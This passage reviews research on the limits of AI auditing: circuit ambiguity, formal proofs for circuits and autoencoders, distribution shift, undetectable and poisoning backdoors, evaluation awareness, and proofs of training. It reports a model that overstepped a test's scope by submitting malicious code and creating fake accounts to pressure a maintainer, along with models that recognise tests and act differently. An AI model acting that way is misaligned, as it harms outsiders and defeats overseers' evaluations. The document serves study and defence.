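*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right. For example, a model that cannot do a long calculation in one pass has to write down the intermediate results. It can take a user's side on a refugee vote without such steps, so the text need not mention the user's influence. The same review describes reasoning as sometimes "performative", meaning that the model keeps writing long after it has settled on its answer. So far, researchers have only measured how often written reasoning is faithful, and nobody has proved that a model's text will always mention what influenced it.

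### Many circuits for one behaviour

A circuit is part of the model itself, unlike a map, a score or a story. Researchers usually accept a circuit as an explanation if it gives the same outputs as the full network when they remove the rest of the network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many different explanations meet such standards. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is small enough that they could list every possible circuit.

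Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. Each could be read in about 536 ways on average, which makes more than 45,000 explanations in total. Multiple readings are possible even for a single unit. For example, if a unit outputs a + b for inputs a and b that are each 0 or 1, its activation is 0, 1 or 2. A researcher who counts any activation above 0 as "yes" will conclude that the unit computes "a or b", while one who counts only 2 as "yes" will conclude that it computes "a and b". The average of 536 includes only readings in which every later unit can also be described as a logical operation on the units before it.

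Some researchers start with a proposed algorithm and search for its intermediate steps in the network. They change a step in the algorithm, make the matching change to the activations, and check whether both produce the same output. This test is stricter, but Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms for XOR and found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each.

Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logical operations reduced the number but did not make the explanation unique. In a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

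These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may behave differently, but they want anyone who believes so to show why. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a case from published research in which two teams studied the same model of an algorithmic task and reached contradictory explanations that both appeared valid. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose choosing between rival explanations by the standards of scientific theories, such as simplicity and success on new data, and they think compact proofs are promising because they meet many of these standards.

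Any of the 85 circuits can predict the network's outputs on the tested inputs, but finding a harmless one isn't enough for an auditor to rule out hidden behaviour. The network may not rely on that circuit, even if the circuit can produce the observed outputs, and another part of the network may determine the outputs on inputs that nobody tried.

### Proving that a circuit matches its network

Verifiers can at least settle whether a circuit keeps matching its network on untried inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Itamar Hadad, Guy Katz and Shahaf Bassan make a copy of the circuit and place it beside the full network, so that both receive the same input. They treat the pair as one larger network and ask the verifier α,β-CROWN to prove that

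|circuit(x) − network(x)| ≤ δ for every x in a region

where δ is a chosen tolerance. The region consists of small neighbourhoods around a batch of images.

The search starts with the whole network and tries to remove one part at a time. It keeps each removal only if the verifier can still prove the match. Ordinary methods do the same but check the match on sampled inputs. The comparison below covers 100 batches for each task, with one circuit per batch, and counts a sampled circuit as robust if it matches the network throughout the region:

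| Task | Sampled circuits that are robust | Average parts: sampled | Average parts: proved | Average time: sampled | Average time: proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.2 s | 50 min |
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.3 s | 10 min |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.1 s | 17 min |
| TaxiNet (taxiing aircraft) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 3 min |

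The proved circuits are robust by construction. On every task, more than half of the sampled circuits stopped matching the network somewhere within a small distance of the images used to find them. The proved circuits needed only a few more parts, but finding them took thousands of times longer.

A circuit also needs some value in place of each part left out. Researchers usually insert zero or the part's average activation, and this choice can determine whether the circuit works. Hadad, Katz and Bassan therefore prove a second property, that the circuit still gives the right output when the missing parts take any values the network could produce on a region of inputs. The verifier checks this by running the full network on a second, independent input and using its activations for the missing parts. Only 33 to 63 percent of the circuits that researchers would have accepted with zeros or averages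 had this property.

Robust circuits can still contain unnecessary parts, and "minimal" has several meanings. To illustrate them, the paper uses a toy network with two yes-or-no inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six parts. The output is the XOR of all the parts, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = x₁, v₃ = x₁, v₄ = x₁ XOR x₂, v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, v₆ = 0

Parts v₂ and v₃ cancel, as do v₄ and v₅, so the network's output is always x₂. Each of these circuits reproduces it:

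| Kind of minimality | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing some one part breaks the circuit | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
| Locally minimal | removing any one part breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of parts breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | no working circuit has fewer parts | v₁ |

The locally minimal circuit still contains two useless parts, v₂ and v₃, which can be removed only together. The subset-minimal circuit has no useless parts, but it suggests that the network computes x₂ from x₁ and a mixture of the two inputs, whereas v₁ suggests that the network simply passes x₂ on. Five circuits in this network are subset-minimal, so even this strong requirement leaves more than one possible explanation. This network has only one smallest circuit, but others could have several, and finding a smallest circuit is computationally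 hard in general.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan proved that their search always ends at a subset-minimal circuit if adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it. The toy network violates this condition, since v₁ works alone but not with v₂. The condition holds, and so does the guarantee, when the circuit has to pass both robustness checks, the missing parts may take values from a region at least as large as the input region, and any mixture of activations from that region counts as possible. This stronger check can be run only on networks the verifier can handle, which so far are small vision networks and not language models.

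### Proving that a replacement network matches its model

Researchers mostly explain language models using the labelled features of a replacement network. This network is either a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs a layer's activations, or a transcoder, which imitates one of the model's components. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) seek worst-case guarantees for replacement networks, pointing out that developers usually check them only on ordinary text.

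They first tested how stable the features are when a sentence is reworded. They took sentences from Wikipedia, picked a word with many meanings in each, and reworded the text before it at three levels. The mildest replaced a single word with a synonym, the next replaced every content word, and the third had a language model rewrite the sentence. They recorded the model's activations at the chosen word for all these versions and found the smallest box containing them. They then used an attack to search the box for the point where the 20 strongest features differed most from the original ones.

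The table gives the overlap between the two sets of 20, averaged over layers. Overlap is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either, so 1 means that nothing changed and 0.33 means that ten of the 20 features stayed:

| Model | Replacement network | One synonym | Synonyms throughout | Full rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
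| Gemma 2 2B | autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

In the worst layer of GPT-2's autoencoder, the overlap fell to 0.27 with one synonym and 0.05 with a full rewrite.

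Ladner and Althoff's main example is a request to explain how someone could "culture" a sample with laboratory equipment. The original sentence activates four biological features, including ones for cell biology and mould growth. The attack found a point within the box for one-synonym changes, such as "somebody" for "someone", where all four drop out of the top eight. A safety filter that relied on these features would let the request through.

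However, the attack can choose any point in the box, and most of them do not come from any real sentence. The figures therefore show how far the features could shift near the rewordings, and the shift for the rewordings themselves may be smaller. An attacker limited to typing text might not reach the worst point.

#### Delta-equivalence

Stable features would not be enough either. A replacement network that always activated the same harmless features would score a perfect 1, whatever the model was doing. Ladner and Althoff therefore also require the replacement to compute nearly the same thing as the original. For a set of activations 𝓗 at some layer, a transcoder T is *δ-equivalent* to the component M that it imitates if

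|M(h) − T(h)| ≤ δ in every coordinate, for every h in 𝓗.

For an autoencoder, which is supposed to return its input unchanged, M(h) is h. The replacement counts as faithful if δ is "sufficiently small", but the definition sets no threshold.

Proving a value of δ involves feeding the same activations to the original component and its replacement, subtracting one output from the other, and having a verifier bound the difference. The search halves δ after each success and doubles it after each failure, then narrows the gap between the values that succeeded and failed. Meanwhile, an attack looks for the largest real difference. The true worst case lies between the largest difference the attack finds and the bound the verifier proves. GPT-2's autoencoder has 24,576 features for 768 activations, so the proof would normally require a lot of computation. But the autoencoder has only one non-linear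 layer, so the verifier can combine the steps on either side of it into a single small table of weights. The median proof search took about 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

In layer 1 of GPT-2, the autoencoder's error for a typical sentence was provably below 1, which is about as much as the rewordings can change the model's activations. The error grew so large in later layers that Ladner and Althoff doubt the features there can still be interpreted meaningfully. The attacks also found larger differences in those layers, so loose bounds cannot fully explain the growth. Transcoders generally had larger errors than autoencoders because they have a harder function to imitate. The other models' autoencoders also became less faithful in later layers.

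#### Retraining for a tighter bound

Ladner and Althoff then retrained the autoencoder for layer 6 of GPT-2 with a penalty on the size of the whole set of possible errors, much like certified training for classifiers. This lowered the provable bound by about 90 percent. The autoencoder also became sparser, averaging 14 active features on an original sentence instead of 74, but it rebuilt those sentences slightly less accurately.

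After retraining, the median bound on the autoencoder's error was still about 50, whereas the boxes of reworded sentences at that layer typically extend only 0.69 from their centre. The proof therefore only limits the error to about 70 times the distance that the rewordings move the activations, though the real error may be much smaller. In a separate test with very small boxes of radius 0.01, retraining raised the median bound from 11 to 30, so a buyer who cares only about inputs almost identical to the original would do better with the standard autoencoder.

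The same calculation shows which features must stay among the top 20. The verifier computes the lowest and highest strengths each feature can have in the box. A feature is safe if fewer than 20 others could reach its lowest strength. After retraining, only two or three of the original 20 were provably safe.

Ladner and Althoff attribute this mainly to GPT-2 itself, which changes its next-token prediction for 21 percent of the one-synonym rewordings. If the model's computation changes, a faithful explanation should change too. This is a reasonable defence of the autoencoder, but it can't explain the whole result. The proof also assumes that every competing feature can reach its highest strength at once, so the true number of stable features could be well above three.

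The proofs also cover only one layer at a time. Each layer's box comes from activations recorded on a sample of rewordings, and nobody has proved that every permitted rewording produces activations inside it. A proof for the whole model would have to show that every input in one layer's box produces an output inside the next layer's box. The current boxes are too small for this, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2.

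### What the certificates say about labels

Both kinds of proof certify that the network, or one of its components, gives nearly the same outputs as a circuit or a replacement on a region of inputs. The proofs don't use the labels that people attach to the features. If someone swapped the labels "mould growth" and "workplace culture", every certificate would remain valid, but an auditor who relied on the labels would draw the wrong conclusion.

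Ladner and Althoff cite a finding that when a language model writes and scores the labels, autoencoders trained on networks with random weights get scores similar to those trained on real models. Such scores hardly depend on what the model has learned, so they provide little information about it. The randomisation test exposed the same failure in saliency maps. Ladner and Althoff also note that autoencoders trained on the same model and data learn different features, and that even a faithful replacement may have no feature for some dangerous concept, in which case an auditor reading the labels would get no warning of it.

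Proving a label correct would require an exact definition of the concept, and neither "mould growth" nor "harmful advice" has one. Auditors can instead test a label statistically. They show people the label and some new sentences, ask them to predict which sentences will activate the feature, and use the number of mistakes to bound the error rate on similar text.

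## Does evidence from testing hold under untested conditions?

An error rate that auditors measure for a feature's label applies only to text like the text they tested. Almost all evidence from testing has this limit, because nobody can test a component under every condition it will meet. The limit matters most to those who rely on statistical bounds. Conditions can change by accident, an attacker can exploit whatever the tests left out, and a language model may detect that it is being tested.

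### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs on which developers tested a model and those it meets in use. In the simplest case only the mixture changes. Suppose a runway camera system misses 1 percent of runways in clear weather and 20 percent in fog. If 5 percent of the test images show fog, the measured failure rate is 1.95 percent. At an airport with fog on 40 percent of approaches, the rate will be 8.6 percent. Developers can predict this from

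r = w₁r₁ + … + wₖrₖ

where each w is the share of one condition in use and each r is the failure rate in that condition. They need to know all the conditions and have tested each one. If no test image shows snow, they have no number to enter for it.

Real inputs often change in ways that nobody has listed. In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) trained a classifier to predict which messages from Telegram channels that report on war would be forwarded most. They used conformal prediction, which gives each message a set of possible labels, with a target of including the right label 90 percent of the time. The sets included the right label for 93 percent of messages in January but 82 percent by May, and the share of confident wrong answers rose from 2 to 9 percent. For Reddit posts about climate, the share of sets that included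 the right label fell from 94 percent in 2019 to 85 percent in 2023.

A runtime monitor can detect some of this drift without access to the right answers. In the same study, the monitor's warning score generally rose with the model's error, with a rank correlation of 0.60 on Telegram and 0.90 on Reddit. These correlations are rough because each data set covered only a handful of months or years.

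### Identical scores, different behaviour

Now suppose the camera system also receives a reading v from a snow sensor, which is 1 in snow and 0 otherwise, and the developers test only in summer. Let s(x) be a score computed from the image. A reliable model reports a runway when s(x) is above 0. A compromised model reports one when

s(x) − 10v

is above 0. In summer v is always 0, so the two models give every image the same score. In winter the compromised model misses every runway with a score of 10 or less.

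Shakhovska and colleagues generalise this in a separation theorem. It covers every measure that depends only on the test inputs, their correct labels and the model's outputs, which includes accuracy, calibration and conformal coverage. For any β between 0 and 1 and any γ between 0 and ½, there are two models, a set of test conditions and a set of conditions of use such that:

- every such measure is the same for both models under the test conditions;
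- the models' sensitivities, meaning how strongly the output responds to each input, differ by at least β on a scale from 0 to 1;
- in use, the compromised model's accuracy is lower by at least γ.

In the proof, the compromised model is the reliable model with a term Wv added to its score, where v is zero throughout testing. Both models therefore give the same output on every test input, and any number calculated from those outputs is also the same. An alarm based on the test scores goes off equally often for both, so if its false-alarm rate is 5 percent, it catches the compromised model 5 percent of the time. The models' sensitivities differ only for v, and a large enough W makes that difference as big as β. In use, v becomes 1 often enough for the changed answers to lower accuracy by γ.

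The input v need not be exactly zero in testing. In a numerical check where v varied slightly (with a standard deviation of up to 0.1), the two models' coverage stayed within half a percentage point, but their sensitivities still differed by about 0.4.

The theorem gives buyers a reason to want access to a model's internals, since anyone who reads the compromised camera model's weights will find the −10. But it shows only that such pairs of models exist, and Shakhovska and colleagues do not claim that deployed models typically contain an input like v. Testers can also look for such an input without reading the weights. The theorem concerns data from the original test conditions, so a tester who suspects the snow sensor can switch it on in August and watch the output change. But it is hard to know what to switch on. If the trigger is a three-word phrase from a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there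 are 125 trillion candidates.

Inspecting a model's internals can also miss failures that occur only under untested conditions. If the extra term were −20·ReLU(v − 0.5), a small change in v from 0 would have no effect, so sensitivities measured in summer would look normal, but snow would still subtract 10. Shakhovska and colleagues found a similar problem when they fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on data in which a rare phrase was associated with one answer. When a fifth of that answer's training examples contained the phrase, adding it to other messages produced the wrong answer 99 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for a model trained without the phrase. Coverage on clean text stayed between 88 and 90 percent, and an audit of the model's explanations on clean text also found nothing. The audit used Integrated Gradients, which attributes none of the output to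 a phrase that is absent from the input.

The audit did better on a simpler classifier of Telegram messages. As the attack became stronger, accuracy on validation data rose from 73 to 89 percent, which would have reassured a developer, while the model's sensitivities drifted steadily from their original profile. But the drift reached only 0.18, below the paper's limit of 0.20 for withholding a certificate.

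### Backdoors that no efficient auditor can detect

A dishonest developer can make the search for a trigger hopeless. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets the holder of a secret key change a model's answer to any input by altering the input slightly. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that buys a loan classifier. The seller then charges applicants for tiny edits to their applications, such as the last digits of the amount requested, that guarantee approval. Whether the bank can find out depends on what it can see:

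| | Auditor who sees only outputs | Auditor who sees the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Access | answers to any inputs the auditor chooses | the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training |
| Models covered | any classifier | classifiers from two specific training methods |
| Assumption | secure digital signatures exist | certain problems about lattices, or about finding a hidden cluster in a random network, are hard |
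| What the auditor cannot do | find even one input where the original and the backdoored model differ | tell a backdoored model from a clean one noticeably better than by guessing |

Both results apply to auditors with a realistic amount of computing time, and an unlimited search would still find the backdoor. The assumptions are unproved, but cryptographers already rely on similar ones in systems such as the digital signatures that protect payments and software updates.

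Seeing the weights helps an auditor, because the result for auditors who see only outputs covers every classifier, while the result for those who also see the weights covers only two training methods. Still, the second result proves that complete access to a model isn't always enough to detect a backdoor. Both training methods leave part of the model at random values and train only the rest, which makes them far simpler than the methods behind large language models. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether other popular methods allow backdoors that are equally hard to detect.

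The theorem also limits what fast verifiers can prove. Suppose a training method always produces robust classifiers but allows an undetectable backdoor of this kind. A sound verifier never certifies the backdoored version, because that version is not robust. If the verifier were fast and usually certified the honest version, its results would distinguish the two, which contradicts the theorem. A fast, sound verifier must therefore reject nearly all the honest models too, so although its certificates can be trusted, honest developers can rarely get one.

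An attacker with less control over training has less power. Many attacks on language models work by poisoning, in which the attacker supplies training examples that connect a trigger to a bad response. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if the model learns the rule for what counts as a trigger only from the labels of such examples, reconstructing the rule cannot be much harder than installing it. If training can learn the rule from 1,000 labelled examples, a defender with 1,000 similar examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attack fails. Kaneko's experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters fitted this pattern. However, the proof assumes that the defender already has examples labelled as triggers and non-triggers, which an auditor with no reason for suspicion will not have.

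### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer who cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. A little further training may not be enough, because the 2022 paper shows that output-only backdoors can survive such training. Randomised smoothing can help if the buyer knows how large the attacker's alterations will be, but an attacker who knows how much noise the buyer will add can plan larger alterations.

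Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, describe a better approach and compare it to handwashing, which removes germs that nobody has seen. Suppose a program should add numbers and keep the last two digits, but gives wrong answers on a random 15 percent of inputs. To compute 37 + 45, the user picks a random number, say 20, and asks the program for 37 + 20 and 45 − 20, then has it add the answers, 57 and 25, to get 82. All three answers are correct about 61 percent of the time. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common result, which is almost certain to be right. Corrupting the program's answer to 37 + 45 in particular achieves nothing, because the user hardly ever asks for that sum directly.

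The same idea works for a trained model if the true pattern in the data has a suitable structure. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for patterns close to a linear function or a polynomial, and for some others, such as shallow decision trees. The method queries the model at points spread over the whole population, whereas smoothing samples only near the input, where an attacker may have corrupted every answer. It requires no assumptions about the supplied model except those the buyer can check, such as good average accuracy.

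The method requires an assumption about the world, and nobody knows of a comparable structure for photographs of runways or for English text. If the pattern is known to be simple, a buyer might do better to train a model from scratch, so the method is useful only if it takes less computation than training would. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such defences could work on real models.

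### Models that recognise tests

A language model may behave differently in use than in testing even if nobody has planted anything, because it can often tell a test from real use, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), 12 models judged whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test or from ordinary use. Given one transcript of each kind, a model would rank the test as more test-like 76 to 89 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In every closed-source family, the newest model did best.

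This measures what models can do when asked. To find out whether models suspect they are being tested while they work, developers usually search the written reasoning for remarks about it. But *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out that the absence of such remarks is no evidence that a model is unaware.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in six open models, a weighted sum of internal activations could distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts well above chance. This shows that the activations contain the information, but it doesn't show that the information affects the models' behavior.

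The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, encountered this problem while investigating a July 2026 incident. The incident occurred while Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 was taking a cybersecurity test with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model acted outside the test's scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

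For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's October 2026 report, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of this type. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, while the newer Claude models did so in 1 percent or fewer. Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently attribute this improvement to better alignment, because the newer models mentioned the possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether they would behave as intended) far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 percent of runs.

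A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a model recognises a fraction a of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, and misbehaves at a rate u whenever it does not suspect a test. The measured rate is then

m = (1 − a)u, which gives u = m/(1 − a)

If testers measure a failure rate of 1 percent and the model recognised 90 percent of the tests, the failure rate in real use could be 10 percent, because all the failures may have occurred in the tests it did not recognise. More tests of the same kind would measure the failure rate under testing more precisely, but would not show what share of the tests the model recognised. Counting the runs in which the model mentions a test gives only a lower limit on that share, so it cannot put an upper limit on the failure rate in real use.

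Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that treats its situation as simulated may take actions it would otherwise avoid. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32 percent of runs, but its reasoning described the tool results as fabricated in 89 percent. Testers still cannot dismiss such behaviour, because models also mistake real situations for simulated ones. Anthropic reviewed four other incidents in which Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

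Good answers to a questionnaire may not carry over to actions either. Järviniemi and colleagues restarted Mythos 5's original task in a simulation and edited its summary of earlier work, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With more of this evidence, the model more often said, when asked, that an attack would cause real harm, but it continued the attack in every run, even with 16 such edits. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

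Developers can make tests harder for a model to recognise, for example by replaying real conversations with it. When Williams and colleagues did this with a new model, it showed signs of evaluation awareness about as often as in real use, and much less often than in traditional tests. However, replayed conversations still contain traces of the model that wrote the earlier replies. Li and colleagues found that the identity of this earlier model explained 8 to 11 percent of the variation in how test-like a conversation seemed, even after they had regenerated the last nine messages.

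### What the weights cannot show about training

Some properties would remain uncertain even after unlimited testing and a complete inspection of the weights, because they are facts about how developers made the model. For example, a model might have a single weight, equal to the average of its training data. The data sets {2, 4} and {1, 5} have no record in common, but both produce the weight 3. If the data are {2, 3, 4} and the person whose record is 3 asks the developer to delete it, retraining without that record gives 3 again, so nobody can tell from the weight whether the developer complied.

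The same ambiguity can arise in large networks. Each training step uses the average adjustment from a small batch of examples, and different batches can have nearly the same average. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that two data sets with no records in common can therefore produce weights that are identical at a computer's precision. It concludes that deletion has to be defined as a procedure, and that developers must supply evidence that they followed it.

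A dishonest developer could exploit this by presenting a false history. *zkUnlearner* (2025) describes an attack in which the developer picks batches that lack the deleted record but closely imitate the effect of batches containing it. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) finds that such batches are extremely rare in realistic data, so a forger would have to use highly unusual examples. An auditor who can see the claimed training data might notice them, but one who sees only the weights could not.

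Inspection can still expose some false claims of deletion. If a model completes a long passage from a private letter, that passage was almost certainly in its training data. Failing to find such a passage proves much less. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) presents two attacks that make a model's outputs look as though data had been deleted, and it argues for evidence from inside the model. Such evidence can reveal an influence that is hidden in the outputs, but it cannot distinguish between two training histories that produce the same weights.

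Differential privacy also depends on the training procedure. For any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set W of possible results, it requires

Pr(training on D gives a result in W) ≤ e^ε × Pr(training on D′ gives a result in W)

where a smaller ε means more privacy. Suppose a person's record is a secret 0 or 1. One developer publishes it as the model's only weight. Another publishes the true value with probability ¾ and the opposite value otherwise. If both publish 1, the two models are identical. But the first developer has revealed the secret with certainty, while the second has a guarantee with e^ε = 3, because the published value is never more than three times as likely under one secret as under the other.

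#### Records and proofs of training

Evidence about these properties has to come from the training process. Developers can keep records of their data and methods, as Vonderhaar and colleagues propose, but an inspector has to trust that the records are true. A *zero-knowledge proof of training* reduces the need for trust. It works roughly as follows:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the training data and the weights, which is a short code that reveals neither but prevents the developer from swapping them later.
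2. The developer computes a proof that an agreed training procedure turns the committed data into the committed weights.
3. The auditor checks the proof without seeing the data or the weights.

*ZKBoost* (2026), which applies the idea to models made of decision trees, sets three requirements for such a system. An honest developer must always be able to produce a valid proof, a developer without suitable data and a matching model must be unable to produce one, and the proof must reveal nothing else. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) extends this to the fine-tuning of language models. Its proof should fail if the developer uses a record from outside the approved set, skips an update or changes the settings. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), an auditor can also query the committed data later, which might include checking for a particular record. The survey warns that proving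 a whole training run is substantially harder than proving that a model produced one output.

A developer can give a valid proof and still misreport which data the model was trained on. The developer who trained on {2, 4} could commit to {1, 5} and correctly prove that training on {1, 5} gives 3. Like earlier work, *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) therefore assumes that the data are authentic, and its guarantee does not cover forged data sets. Auditors would need separate evidence of where the data came from, such as signatures from the data's suppliers.

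The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training. A developer who controls only those numbers can plant a backdoor that survives a full inspection of the weights, and differential privacy fails if the developer chooses the noise. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest in the 2022 paper that the buyer could supply the random numbers, or that several independent servers could generate them together. They add that verified training suits a buyer who rents only computing power. If the buyer also relies on the seller to choose the data and the method, the proof would show only that the seller used the data and method it chose, even if it chose them maliciously.
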